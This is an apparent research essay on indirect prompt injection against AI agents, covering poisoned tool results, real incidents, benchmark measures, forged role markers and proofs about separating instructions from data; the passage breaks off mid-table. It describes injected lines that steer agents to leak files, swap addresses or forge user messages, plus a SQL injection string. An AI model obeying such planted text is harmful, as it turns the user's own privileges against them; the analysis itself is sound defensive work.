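# Why AI agents cannot reliably tell poisoned tool results from benign ones, and what separating data from control requires

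## How tool results reach an agent, and what poisoning them means

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works on a user's request by calling tools, which are functions that search files, open web pages, send email or query a database. Whatever a tool returns is a tool result. Much of the text in tool results comes from people the user has never met, such as the sender of an email or the owner of a website. A poisoned tool result contains text that an attacker wrote to change what the agent does or reports. That text may be an instruction or a false statement. Security researchers call the attack indirect prompt injection, because the attacker's text reaches the model through content it reads rather than through the user's request.

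Defenders have two broad options. The first is to use behavioural defences, which rely on a model's learned judgement. The agent or a separate detector reads the text and decides whether it looks like an attack. The second is to build the software so that a wrong judgement does little harm, chiefly by keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides which tools to call. Which option deserves trust depends on how text gets into a model.

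### The agent loop

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The sequence the model is currently given is its context, and the context window is the maximum length of that sequence. The model computes its probabilities using only the context and its weights, which were set during training.

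Suppose a user types: "Find the notes from Monday's budget meeting and email a summary to Ruth. Her address is in the notes." The agent has separate tools for searching the user's files, opening a file and sending email.

1. The agent's code assembles the context: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each tool, and the user's request.
2. The model writes a tool call, which is the name of a tool plus its arguments in a fixed format. Here it calls the search tool with the words "budget meeting".
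3. The code runs the search and appends the result, a list of file names, to the context.
4. The model runs again on the longer context and writes a call that opens the notes. The code appends their full text.
5. The model runs again. Ruth's address is now in the context, and the model writes a call that sends her a summary. Once the code has appended a confirmation, the model writes a closing message to the user and the loop ends.

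Special tokens called role markers show where the system prompt, the user's request and each tool result begin. The model processes these markers as tokens, like the rest of its input. Training teaches it to treat text differently depending on the marker in front of it, but nothing in the architecture stops the text of a tool result from influencing the next call. The agent needs that influence to use information from a tool result, such as Ruth's address.

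### Three ways to poison the notes

Say the notes sit in a shared document that an outside contractor can edit, and the contractor is the attacker.

The most direct edit adds a line telling AI assistants to send the user's recent contracts to an outside address before doing anything else. A model that complies will open files and send an email that the user's request didn't call for. The contractor has then changed the agent's control flow, meaning which tools it calls, in what order and under what conditions.

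A subtler edit replaces Ruth's address with one that the contractor owns. The agent searches, opens the notes and sends one email, exactly as it would with unaltered notes, but the summary goes to the contractor. The edit changes the data flow (which values reach which tool calls) but not the control flow, and the document contains no instruction to spot.

The contractor could also write that the finance director has approved sending the full budget to the auditors, and supply an address for them. This text contains no command, but a model that believes it may send the file, which changes the control flow. Or the model may only repeat the claim in its summary, so that Ruth believes in an approval that never happened and acts on it herself. If the user had asked the agent to send the budget "if finance has approved it", the false claim would satisfy the user's own condition. The kind of attack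 therefore depends on how the poisoned text affects the tool calls, and its grammar is a poor guide to that.

Attackers have already tried to show office workers false values this way. Barracuda, an email security company, described an invoice email with hidden text that told a summarising assistant to add a fake priority item changing a vendor's payment details, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*. In that scheme, an employee who has read the summary sends the money, not the assistant.

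The distinction matters for defence. If a planner settles the list of calls in advance, without ever reading the notes, the added instruction can't change that list, but the agent will still use the false address.

### What the attacker controls

A threat model sets out what an attacker can do. In most of this research, the attacker can write some of the data the agent reads but controls neither the user's request nor the agent's code. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, call this attacker a content injector, who can post comments, documentation or web pages but cannot edit the system prompt or intercept what passes between user and agent. They also consider attackers who publish malicious tools or tamper with network traffic. These cases are harder and different in kind, since a malicious tool can do damage without influencing a model's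 output.

Within its limits, the threat model assumes an attacker with ample knowledge and time to prepare. The contractor may know which model and tools the agent uses, and may spend weeks practicing the attack on a private copy.

Editing the document also gives the contractor use of the agent's privileges, which an edit would not ordinarily do. The agent can open the user's contracts and send mail from the user's account, though the contractor has no right to do either. Security engineers have long called such a program a confused deputy, because it uses privileges the attacker lacks on the attacker's behalf. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because he thinks developers can reduce the risk but not remove it.

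### From a 2022 coinage to working attacks

The term prompt injection dates from 2022. Developers had begun to build products that pasted someone else's text below the developer's instructions and sent both to a model as one prompt, and the pasted text could override the instructions. The programmer Simon Willison popularised the term that September, comparing the attack to SQL injection, a much older attack on databases. In the early cases, the attacker was usually the person typing text into the product.

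Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that the attacker and the user could be different people. They built test applications around OpenAI's models, including an assistant that could read and send email, and they also attacked Bing Chat, then Microsoft's search assistant. Instructions hidden in the source of a web page made Bing Chat try to coax out the user's real name and pass it on inside a link. In the email application, an incoming message made the model read the address book and forward the message to the contacts in it, spreading the poison like a computer worm. Bing Chat's filters blocked certain prompts when a user typed them, but the same prompts got through when the model read them on a page. These demonstrations established that the route existed, but they used prepared content and reported no success rates, and the attack on the coding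 assistant GitHub Copilot was much less effective inside larger programs.

In 2025 the security group Aim Labs found the same route in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used office product, and showed that a single email could make it leak a user's private data without the user clicking on anything. *EchoLeak* (2025) reports that Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

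From December 2025, Cline, the maker of a coding assistant, ran an agent that sorted incoming reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anyone with an account could file a report, and the agent could run shell commands, so instructions in a report's title could get an attacker's code running on Cline's build system, as Rizwan (2026) explains in *Post-mortem*. The attacker could then plant files in a cache that the release process also used, and so reach the secret tokens for publishing Cline's software. The researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, but Cline did nothing until he made it public on 9 February. It then removed the agent within half an hour but deleted the wrong token. On 17 February someone used the token that still worked to publish an unauthorised release, which stayed up for about eight hours and installed an extra program that Rizwan describes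 as harmless.

Rizwan describes the injection as possible but does not document anyone carrying it out, so the incident is better evidence about the design than about a particular attack. He writes that letting a model with a shell read strangers' text was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

In a December 2026 case, the company that ran the service wrote the poisoned text itself. Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool returned error responses that contained instructions for AI agents, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). A developer making ordinary cloud queries got back about 7,000 bytes of English text, with instructions for the agent to report the computer's login name and public network address, the model it ran on and the instructions it was working under. Alibaba Cloud described this as a countermeasure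 against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop returning such prompts. The Hacker News found no sign that any agent had complied, and one other user could not reproduce the behaviour. The developer had checked that the server's certificate was genuine, but knowing where the text came from did not settle whether an agent should obey it.

Serious attacks still seem to be a small share of the prompt injections on the open web. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for known injection phrases in Common Crawl, an archive whose monthly snapshots hold two to three billion pages. Most of the matches were pranks, attempts to make assistants recommend a business, or notices meant to keep AI systems away. Attempts at data theft were few and crude, although the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The true number of poisoned tool results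 is unknown, because the archive holds no private email and little social media, and a search for known phrases cannot detect false data such as a wrong address.

### The older parallel, and where it breaks down

Mixing commands with data caused security problems long before language models. In a buffer overflow, a program copies input into a fixed stretch of memory without checking the input's length. Any excess overwrites neighbouring memory, which may hold the address of the instruction the processor will run next. An attacker who controls the excess can then control what the computer does.

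SQL injection works on databases that take commands in a language called SQL. Imagine a website that looks up customers by gluing a visitor's input into a command:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '` + input + `'`

When a visitor types `Ruth`, the database returns the record for Ruth. If the visitor instead types `' OR '1'='1`, the input closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every customer's record.

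Parameterised queries solve this for any program that uses them properly. The program sends the command with a placeholder in it, `SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?`, and the database works out the command's structure from that alone. The program sends the visitor's input separately, as a value for the placeholder. A quotation mark in the input therefore can't change the command, and the database searches for the hostile string as a customer name and finds no match.

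David C argues that the same is not possible for prompts, because a database handles commands and data differently, whereas a model only ever predicts the next token. The security researcher Ariel Fogel made much the same point at a 2026 conference covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026). Fogel said that the system prompt, user request and retrieved content arrive as one token sequence, and that no reliable mechanism enforces a ranking among them. Researchers have also proved limits on how well any model can recover the provenance of text, the record of where it came from, once the sequence has lost it.

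Better markers would solve only part of the problem. A database can look up a name without understanding it, but an agent has to understand the notes to find the address and decide what belongs in the summary. Users also ask agents to follow instructions that other people wrote, such as a set-up guide or a colleague's to-do list. These tasks require the data to influence what the agent does, so a rule that blocked all such influence would make the agent useless.

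Even in databases, separating commands from data stops the data from altering the commands but doesn't ensure that the data is true. If someone has stored a false address in the customer table, a parameterised query will still return it.

### Measuring attacks and defences

The basic measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. This rate can mislead on its own, because an agent that refuses to send any email scores zero on email theft. Researchers therefore also report benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking. For detectors, they report the false-positive rate, the share of benign items flagged as attacks. That rate is hard to keep low. When Google ran a naive search of the web for injections, most of what it found was harmless, and much of that was research papers and security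 articles about prompt injection.

Many experiments on these defences use *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that measures how well agents complete office, banking, travel and messaging tasks when their tool results contain attacks. It has four simulated environments with working tools and realistic contents. Each environment has a set of user tasks and a set of attacker goals, and every pairing of a task with a goal is a security case.

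| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messaging, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The benchmark has since grown: *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 pairs.

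In each case the benchmark plants the attack where an outsider could have written it, such as in the body of an email, and then runs the agent. Ordinary code then inspects the environment to check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it completed the attacker's. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because a successful injection might also hijack the judge. Besides benign utility and the attack success rate, they report utility under attack, which is the share of security cases in which the agent finishes the user's task with no harmful side effects.

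In their 2024 scores, which are now out of date, the more capable models were often easier to attack, probably because weaker models failed to complete the attacker's task even after falling for the injection. A low attack success rate, including in newer results, can therefore reflect a model's inability to carry out the task as much as its resistance to the injection.

A defence's score also depends on which attacks it was tested against. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that it is very easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack, so they made AgentDojo open to new attacks and sometimes count a case as lost if any one of several attacks succeeds. Their example attacker goals are mostly actions the user never requested, such as sending money to a stranger's account. Scores on such goals are little evidence of whether a defence stops poisoned data from influencing the agent's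 answers. For example, a hotel listing that tricks the agent into always recommending that hotel, an attack they describe, could get past a design that keeps the planner isolated.

*StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which puts helpful third-party instructions in tool results and requires agents to revise their plans as they go. A defence that ignores every instruction in a tool result will fail some of AgentDyn's legitimate tasks.

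## Why a model cannot be sure where its text came from

An agent's code records which text came from the user and which from a tool, but the model receives all of it as one sequence of tokens. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, and Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that a model can't reliably determine where each part of that sequence came from, however well developers train it. They are right that training gives no guarantee, but they prove less than they claim. Both papers also give too little attention to the objection that a system can reserve markers that outside text cannot produce.

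### From two sentences to one sum

In the budget example, the user has typed "email a summary to Ruth", and the contractor has added a line to the notes that reads "email the contracts to this address". A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's main language models, first replaces each token with an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that it looks up in a table with one row per token. The table has only one row for "email", so both occurrences start out as the same vector, whoever wrote them.

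The vectors for the two uses of "email" start out the same but soon differ. The model also encodes each token's position, and each layer updates the vector at every position using the vectors at earlier positions. After a layer or two, the vector for the user's "email" reflects the request around it, while the contractor's reflects the notes.

Attention is the mechanism that carries information between positions. Pant and colleagues split its output into a trusted part and an untrusted part:

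$$\tilde h_c^{(\ell)} = \sum_{j\in T}\alpha_{cj}^{(\ell)}\,W_V^{(\ell)}\,h_j^{(\ell-1)} \;+\; \sum_{j\in U}\alpha_{cj}^{(\ell)}\,W_V^{(\ell)}\,h_j^{(\ell-1)}$$

- $c$ is the position that the layer is updating. The last position in the context matters most, because the model computes its next token from the vector there.
- $\ell$ is the number of the layer.
- $T$ is the set of trusted positions, such as those of the user's request, and $U$ is the set of untrusted positions, such as those of the notes.
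- $h_j^{(\ell-1)}$ is the vector at position $j$ as the previous layer left it.
- $W_V^{(\ell)}$ is a grid of learned numbers that converts this vector into a contribution. The layer uses the same grid for every position, trusted or not.
- $\alpha_{cj}^{(\ell)}$ is the attention weight, which sets how much position $j$ contributes to position $c$. The weights add up to 1, and the model computes them from the vectors themselves.
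- $\tilde h_c^{(\ell)}$ is the resulting sum, which the rest of the model goes on to process.

Suppose each contribution were a single number, with 3 coming from the trusted positions and 4 from the untrusted ones. The next step would receive only their sum, 7, which could also come from a trusted 5 and an untrusted 2. The formula doesn't keep the two parts separate or limit the size of the untrusted one. Real vectors hold hundreds or thousands of numbers, so such coincidences are much less likely.

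### The inseparability argument

Pant and colleagues set out to show that a system built this way cannot guarantee a property they call semantic-faithful control. It concerns "control-authoritative outputs", which are decisions to refuse a request, authorise a tool call, route a request under a policy or write to memory. Let $s$ be any trusted text, and let $u$ and $u'$ be any two untrusted texts that mean the same thing for the task. The model has the property if it always assigns these decisions the same probabilities after $s$ and $u$ as after $s$ and $u'$. Untrusted text can then affect the decisions only through its meaning, so swapping in look-alike characters or adding a meaningless string at the end should change nothing.

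The proof starts from the attention sum. If the untrusted positions have any attention weight, the notes contribute to the vector from which the model computes its tool calls. Standard attention gives every visible position at least a little weight, so this condition nearly always holds. Pant and colleagues call the result control-path exposure. It establishes that a path from the notes to the tool calls exists, but not how much the notes influence those calls. The path also exists when an agent reads harmless notes and handles them perfectly.

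The proof then turns to provenance. Imagine an ideal guesser that sees one vector and has to decide whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, when both are equally likely. The lowest error rate it can achieve is

$$P_e^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV is the total variation distance between the two sources' probability distributions. To calculate it, take the difference between the two probabilities for each possible observation, ignore the signs, add the differences up and halve the total. TV is 0 when both sources produce everything equally often and 1 when they never produce the same thing.

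A toy case with three phrasings shows how the formula works.

| Phrasing | Probability if trusted | Probability if untrusted | Difference | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Trusted |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | Either |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Untrusted |

The differences add up to 0.8, so TV is 0.4 and the least possible error is ½(1 − 0.4) = 0.3. Counting the mistakes directly gives the same answer. Half of all texts are untrusted and a tenth of those use phrasing A, so the guesser wrongly trusts 5% of all texts. It wrongly distrusts the trusted texts that use phrasing C, which are another 5%. Phrasing B makes up 40% of texts and gives no clue, so the guesser gets half of those wrong, which adds 20% and brings the total to 30%.

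But attackers choose their own phrasing. An attacker who copied the trusted frequencies exactly would reduce TV to 0 and raise the error to 0.5, no better than a coin toss. Pant and colleagues expect attackers with larger budgets to get closer to this, but don't prove it.

The overlap is easy to establish for the embeddings of single tokens, because a token that appears in both sources has the same embedding in each. Pant and colleagues compared published system prompts with 50,000 user messages and found that between 62% and 82% of the distinct tokens in the system prompts also appeared in the user messages, depending on the tokenizer (the program that turns text into tokens).

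The last part of the proof concerns training. A single message can be paraphrased, translated or encoded in an enormous number of ways, and developers can train on only a finite number of them. Correct behaviour on those examples doesn't establish correct behaviour on the rest unless the architecture enforces it. As evidence of such gaps, Pant and colleagues cite published attacks that turn a refusal into compliance by appending a seemingly meaningless string to a harmful request.

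From these three parts they conclude that no mechanism working only inside the shared pipeline can guarantee semantic-faithful control.

### Where the proof falls short

An agent chooses its tool calls using vectors that reflect the whole context, not the embedding of one word. For these vectors, the provenance formula gives a non-zero error only if trusted and untrusted contexts also produce overlapping vectors. The paper lists this overlap as an assumption, on the grounds that a model with fully separated vectors couldn't process user input in the same space as its instructions. That doesn't follow, because two groups of vectors could be alike in every respect except for one number, set to 1 for trusted text and 0 for untrusted text. A model could process both groups in the same space and always use that number to tell them apart.

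Pant and colleagues also compared the vectors for 300 system prompts with those for 300 user messages in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The distance between the two groups, measured by maximum mean discrepancy, rose from 0.61 at the input to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 by layer 31. They interpreted this as substantial overlap at every layer, but two groups can be close together by this measure without having a single point in common. The two groups also contained different texts, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of provenance.

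However, *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely leave different vectors at the last position. For any two different prompts, the weight settings that would produce identical vectors form a set of zero volume, just as a curve drawn on a sheet of paper has zero area. Random starting weights have zero probability of falling in that set, and ordinary training doesn't move them into it. The theorem assumes smooth components and exact arithmetic, so it can fail under heavy rounding. In billions of comparisons on six real models, Nikolaou and colleagues found no two prompts with the same vector.

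Adding trusted and untrusted contributions together does not in itself erase the differences between inputs. The vectors can preserve a record of the source if the token sequence contains one, but if the same sequence could have come from either source, the vectors will be identical in both cases.

The final step of the inseparability proof has a separate problem. It infers that semantic-faithful control fails on a phrasing that training never covered because nothing certifies the model's behaviour there. But a calculator tested on a thousand sums may still get the next one right, even though the tests don't certify that answer. The argument supports the claim that success on a finite set of examples can't by itself guarantee semantic-faithful control, but it doesn't show that every model violates this property.

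The paper's behavioural test did not catch a model doing so either. Pant and colleagues tried five known attack techniques on two small models, and both models refused every time. The attacks changed the length and wording of the refusals, which the researchers concede is not a violation under their strict definition. The published attacks with meaningless strings are better evidence, but only about the models they worked on.

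It is also doubtful that semantic-faithful control is the right property. Pant and colleagues call it a minimum requirement for secure agents, and they infer from their theorem that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible. But the property requires an agent to treat different encodings of a message consistently, while the danger of injection is that the agent follows a message from the wrong person. An agent that obeyed the contractor's line in every possible phrasing would satisfy the property. An agent that read plain notes but refused to open encoded ones would violate it and be no less safe.

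### The claim that any learned boundary can be forged

Bhattarai and Vu, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, define command-data separation as a property of the whole system, in which trusted software classifies every input as either a command or data. The classification must rest on an authenticated channel or a fixed feature of the representation, never on what the text appears to mean. The software must be able to check the classification before anything executes, and attacker-controlled input must not be able to change it. No input classed as data may trigger an operation reserved for commands.

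Their theorem covers agents that put trusted and untrusted text into one token stream and tell them apart using only the tokens' content and the model's internal computation. They claim that for any classifier learned under those conditions, some attacker-written text will make the model treat untrusted words as a trusted instruction "with non-zero probability". The same would apply to a separate detector that reads the same stream.

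The proof is a short sketch based on the attacker's control over the content that a classifier relies on. The attacker can therefore imitate a system prompt or search for wording that the classifier mislabels. This describes attacks well, but as a proof it mostly restates its premise. An attacker may be able to choose any text without any of it succeeding. For example, no attacker could fool a filter that classed everything as data, although an agent with that filter would also ignore its user. The theorem therefore lacks a necessary condition about the classifier's usefulness.

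The phrase "non-zero probability" also makes the claim weaker than it looks. A language model gives every next token some probability, so unless the surrounding software rules out unlikely tokens, the model has a tiny chance of making almost any tool call even with no attacker present. A security engineer needs to know whether an attacker can raise that chance enough to matter, and the theorem gives no figure.

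Bhattarai and Vu claim only that training alone can't provide a deterministic guarantee, not that every deployment will be compromised or that training never helps. That claim is sound, because a learned boundary comes with no proof that it holds against inputs chosen to cross it.

### Markers that outside text cannot produce

Both papers dismiss role markers because an attacker can write them too. This flaw is common in today's software, but it can be avoided.

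A tokenizer gives each token a number, and developers can reserve some numbers for markers. For example, OpenAI's format for its open gpt-oss models uses special tokens to separate messages and gives each message a role. The guide to the format ranks the roles for cases where instructions conflict, from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. Mistral's *Control Tokens* describes markers that exist only as numbers, with no corresponding text, so a user cannot type them.

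Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, state the condition for this to work. Let $C$ be the set of reserved numbers, and let $E(t)$ be the sequence of numbers that the tokenizer produces from a text $t$. Attackers cannot forge a marker if

$$E(t)\cap C=\varnothing \quad\text{for every text } t \text{ that an attacker could write.}$$

Yang and colleagues split the tokenizer's work in two so that outside text never turns into a reserved number. Trusted code inserts the markers directly as reserved numbers, while messages and tool results go through an encoder that cannot produce those numbers from any text. This guarantee comes from how the tokenizer is built, so nobody has to list the strings an attacker might try. The method also leaves every character of the message intact, whereas filters that delete or alter suspicious strings damage legitimate text about markers.

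Few developers seem to do this. Yang and colleagues examined 256 tokenizers from among the most downloaded open models and found that every one could turn text in a user's message into a reserved marker. The setting developers usually recommend as a fix left 57% of the tokenizers open to forgery, because it often misses the markers around tool calls and results. A Mistral model also accepted forged markers under standard tokenization, so the software people run can undo a sound design.

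Where the condition does hold, a guesser in the toy case who could see the markers would have six possible observations instead of three, because each phrasing could follow either a user marker or a tool marker. Each observation could come from only one source, so TV would be 1 and the least possible error would be 0, even if the attacker copied the user's phrasing perfectly. Given the result of Nikolaou and colleagues, the model's vectors should preserve that difference too. The overlap that Pant and colleagues assume therefore need not exist in a system with properly reserved markers.

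Reserved markers meet only part of what Bhattarai and Vu ask for. They provide a classification that content can't forge, but they don't stop text marked as data from triggering a command. An ideal guesser could use the markers to recover the text's provenance without error, but the model's choice of tool calls need not depend on that provenance.

### What models do with genuine markers

Experiments confirm that models often fail to act on the markers they are given. Yang and colleagues planted an injected instruction in the data for simple tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, and ran five open models. They also tested a defence that turns forged markers into ordinary text. With a system prompt that only stated the task, a plain injected instruction with no markers succeeded about 62% of the time, with or without the defence. An attack that forged the start of a new user message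 succeeded 99.9% of the time under standard tokenization and 92.8% with the defence, so text that only looked like a boundary was nearly as effective as a real one.

The markers do matter in some settings. In the two tested models that had tool markers, making the markers unforgeable cut the success rate of forged tool results from 33% to 7%, with nearly all of the drop in one model. The benefit was larger when the system prompt told the model to treat the user's message as data. On Llama 3.1 8B, this warning stopped almost all plain injections but almost none of the forged user messages, which succeeded 98% of the time. Unforgeable markers reduced that to 50%. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, likewise found that a reserved marker accounts for much of a forged message's authority in three of the four model families they tested.

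These results concern forged markers that give an attacker's text more authority. Agents also need genuine tool markers to reduce that authority, and the evidence on whether they do is discouraging. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied how models represent roles internally, using probes, which are simple classifiers that identify a role from a model's vectors. They trained the probes on identical passages of web text placed inside different role markers, so that the probes could learn to distinguish the roles only from the markers. They then applied the probes to real conversations on four open models.

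When user messages had the correct markers, the probes gave an average probability of 84% to nearly 100% that the text was the user's. Ye and colleagues then put the same messages inside real tool markers. The probability of "user" still stayed between 76% and 88%, and the probability of "tool" never reached 20%, so the way the text was written affected the result more than the markers did.

The vectors may still have contained the marker in a form that this type of probe, which looks for one simple pattern, can't detect. But the pattern it did detect was related to behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make one of the models leak a file, Ye and colleagues kept the malicious command fixed and varied the text around it. The attack success rate was 2% when the probe rated the command least like user text and 70% when it rated the command most like user text.

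Models can also learn to rely on position instead of the markers. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned to separate roles privileged only the text nearest the start of the context. Putting other text before the key instruction in the system prompt undermined the separation, even though the instruction was still inside the correct markers. A test that always put the key instruction first would not have revealed this problem.

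### What survives, and which designs are exempt

The system's code can give the model unforgeable evidence of where each stretch of text came from, but nothing in a standard transformer forces the model to act on that evidence when it calls tools. Training may make the model do so very reliably, but it does not prove that the model will withstand text an attacker has designed to make it fail.

Even a marker that the model always obeyed would give it little information about who wrote the text. The marker shows that the notes arrived through a tool, but a colleague and the contractor may both have written lines in the same document, and an attacker's line can have the same wording as an honest author's.

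Pant and colleagues exempt several types of architecture from their theorem:

- Separate networks process trusted and untrusted text, and the two exchange information only through a restricted interface.
- A fixed mask stops untrusted positions from contributing to control decisions, which sets the untrusted part of the attention sum to zero.
- Every vector carries a permanent provenance tag that outside text cannot write and attention cannot alter. They cite an early design that gives instructions and data different embeddings.
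- A policy engine outside the transformer decides on tool calls, routing and memory writes.

The permanent tag is hard to justify as an exemption. It makes provenance recoverable, as a reserved marker does, but the untrusted vectors still enter the sum and the model still has to learn what to do about the tag. Pant and colleagues note, in discussing position, that even perfect knowledge of where text came from would not stop the text from influencing control decisions. A mask prevents that influence, but the agent then needs another way to get Ruth's address into the email call.

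Bhattarai and Vu exempt systems in which a trusted component outside the model verifies the provenance of each input. In their proposed design, the model can only suggest actions, and a monitor, which is a trusted ordinary program, allows or denies each tool call under fixed rules. They guarantee that a correctly built monitor will never execute an action its rules forbid, whatever the model has read. The guarantee doesn't cover harm done through permitted actions, such as emailing the contractor when the rules let the agent email anyone.

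## When an honest message and an attack look the same

If developers completely solved the provenance problem, a model would know who wrote every word in its context and take this into account whenever it called a tool. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that attackers could still succeed, because whether an action is right often depends on facts the text doesn't establish. Their central argument holds and can be proved in a few lines. But it applies only when the agent can't check those facts, and their largest experiment tests something else.

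### A fact outside the email

Suppose an employee emails a company's refund agent a customer's details and adds that the refund "has been approved by the department head". The agent has correct information about who wrote the email and about the department head's authority to approve refunds. But the email would read the same whether the approval happened or the employee invented it, so the agent can't tell from the text whether it should pay or whether the employee is an attacker trying to get the refund paid.

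Some ambiguous messages are easier to resolve. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." If the user asked for a summary of the document, the agent should treat the sentence as content. If the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, it should obey. The agent has the information to choose because it can see the user's request, whereas in the refund case the deciding fact is missing from everything the agent can see.

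The budget notes can cause the same problem without any claim of permission. The address in the notes may be Ruth's real one, or the contractor may have put a false one there. Either way, the agent sees one plausible address, and the user has told it to use the address it finds.

### The pairwise theorem

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make the argument precise by comparing two states of the world. In the honest state, $w_H$, the action is right. In the attack state, $w_A$, the same action is wrong. In any state $w$ the agent observes

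$$O(w) = (z(w),\,u(w))$$

where $z(w)$ is the information it has verified and $u(w)$ is everything else, such as the text of the email. The theorem concerns pairs for which $O(w_H)=O(w_A)$, so that the agent observes exactly the same thing in both states. Such a pair is a tie.

1. The agent's policy sets the probability of acting, given what the agent observes. Call this probability $p$.
2. The agent observes the same thing in both states, so $p$ is the same in both.
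3. In the attack state, acting is the mistake, and the agent makes it with probability $p$.
4. In the honest state, refusing is the mistake, and the agent makes it with probability $1-p$.

The two error rates therefore add up to

$$p + (1-p) = 1.$$

An agent that falls for the attack 5% of the time will refuse the identical honest message 95% of the time. A more capable model or a separate detector with the same information faces the same limit, because neither can respond to a difference that its input doesn't contain. Randomizing the decision doesn't help either, because the limit already allows for random choices.

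The result is closely related to the formula for guessing provenance. If what the agent observes varies within each state, its two error rates add up to at least $1-\mathrm{TV}$, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of observations in the two states. In a tie, TV is 0. Any clue that appears more often in attacks than in honest messages raises TV, which makes a better policy possible.

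The theorem fixes the sum of the error rates but not the best balance between them. That depends on how common attacks are and how much each mistake costs. Suppose the company receives 1,000 refund emails that look alike to the agent, of which 990 are honest and 10 are false. Paying a false claim costs $500, and refusing an honest one costs $20 in delay and staff time. The expected cost in dollars is

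$$10 \times 500\,p + 990 \times 20\,(1-p) = 19{,}800 - 14{,}800\,p.$$

The cost falls as $p$ rises, so the company should always pay. If 50 of the emails were false, it should always refuse.

| Policy | Cost with 10 false emails | Cost with 50 false emails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay every claim | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| Refuse every claim | $19,800 | $19,000 |
| Toss a coin | $12,400 | $22,000 |
| Check every claim for $2 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

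Refusing becomes cheaper than paying once more than about 38 of the 1,000 emails are false. The company can't count on the number staying below that, because attackers who discover that it always pays have a reason to send more false claims.

The last row assumes a check that is always right. With such a check, the theorem no longer applies to the emails. If the finance system holds a record of every real approval and the agent looks there, the verified information $z$ differs between the two states. The agent can then pay only when there is a record, and it will make no errors of either kind.

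### Whether an attacker can always find a tie

The theorem assumes that an honest message and an attack look the same, and derives what follows. It doesn't show that every deployment contains such a pair. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that every deployment does, because an attacker can supply a false statement that would justify the action if it were true. A defender who rejects all such statements will also block the true ones.

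To create a tie, however, the attacker needs a statement that would justify the action and that the agent can't check. The people who run the system have some control over what justifies an action and what the agent can check. For example, the company could decide that an approval counts only once it is in the finance system. An email alone could then never justify a refund, even if the department head really had agreed to it in person. This rule removes the tie because the agent should withhold the refund until the approval is recorded, whether or not the email is honest. Honest employees would face a short delay while they get the approval recorded.

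A general assistant is harder to protect this way because its users want it to handle messages nobody anticipated, and few of the claims in those messages can be checked against a record. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that signatures, outside records or a question to the user can resolve particular cases. They argue that each method covers only some of the claims an attacker could make, so a fully autonomous agent will always face a trade-off between complying too readily and refusing too often. The prediction is reasonable for agents with broad tasks and powerful tools, but the proof doesn't establish it. The prediction is also wrong for an agent whose few permitted actions all depend on facts it can look up.

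### Contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian use a theory of privacy called contextual integrity to work out which facts an attacker might lie about. Nissenbaum (2004) argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* that information should be gathered and shared according to the norms of its setting. A patient expects a doctor to discuss a diagnosis with a specialist, for example, but not with the patient's employer. On this view, sharing information doesn't violate privacy if it follows those norms. Even a critique, *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, describes it as perhaps the dominant theory of privacy among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science.

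Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes a flow of information with five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information may pass, such as the subject's consent or a judge's warrant. Leaving out any of the five makes the description ambiguous.

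Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the parameters from flows of information to actions in general. Applied to the refund, they look like this:

| Parameter | In a medical referral | In the refund email |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The patient's doctor | The employee asking for the refund |
| Recipient | A specialist | The customer who would receive the money |
| Subject | The patient | The company, whose money is at stake |
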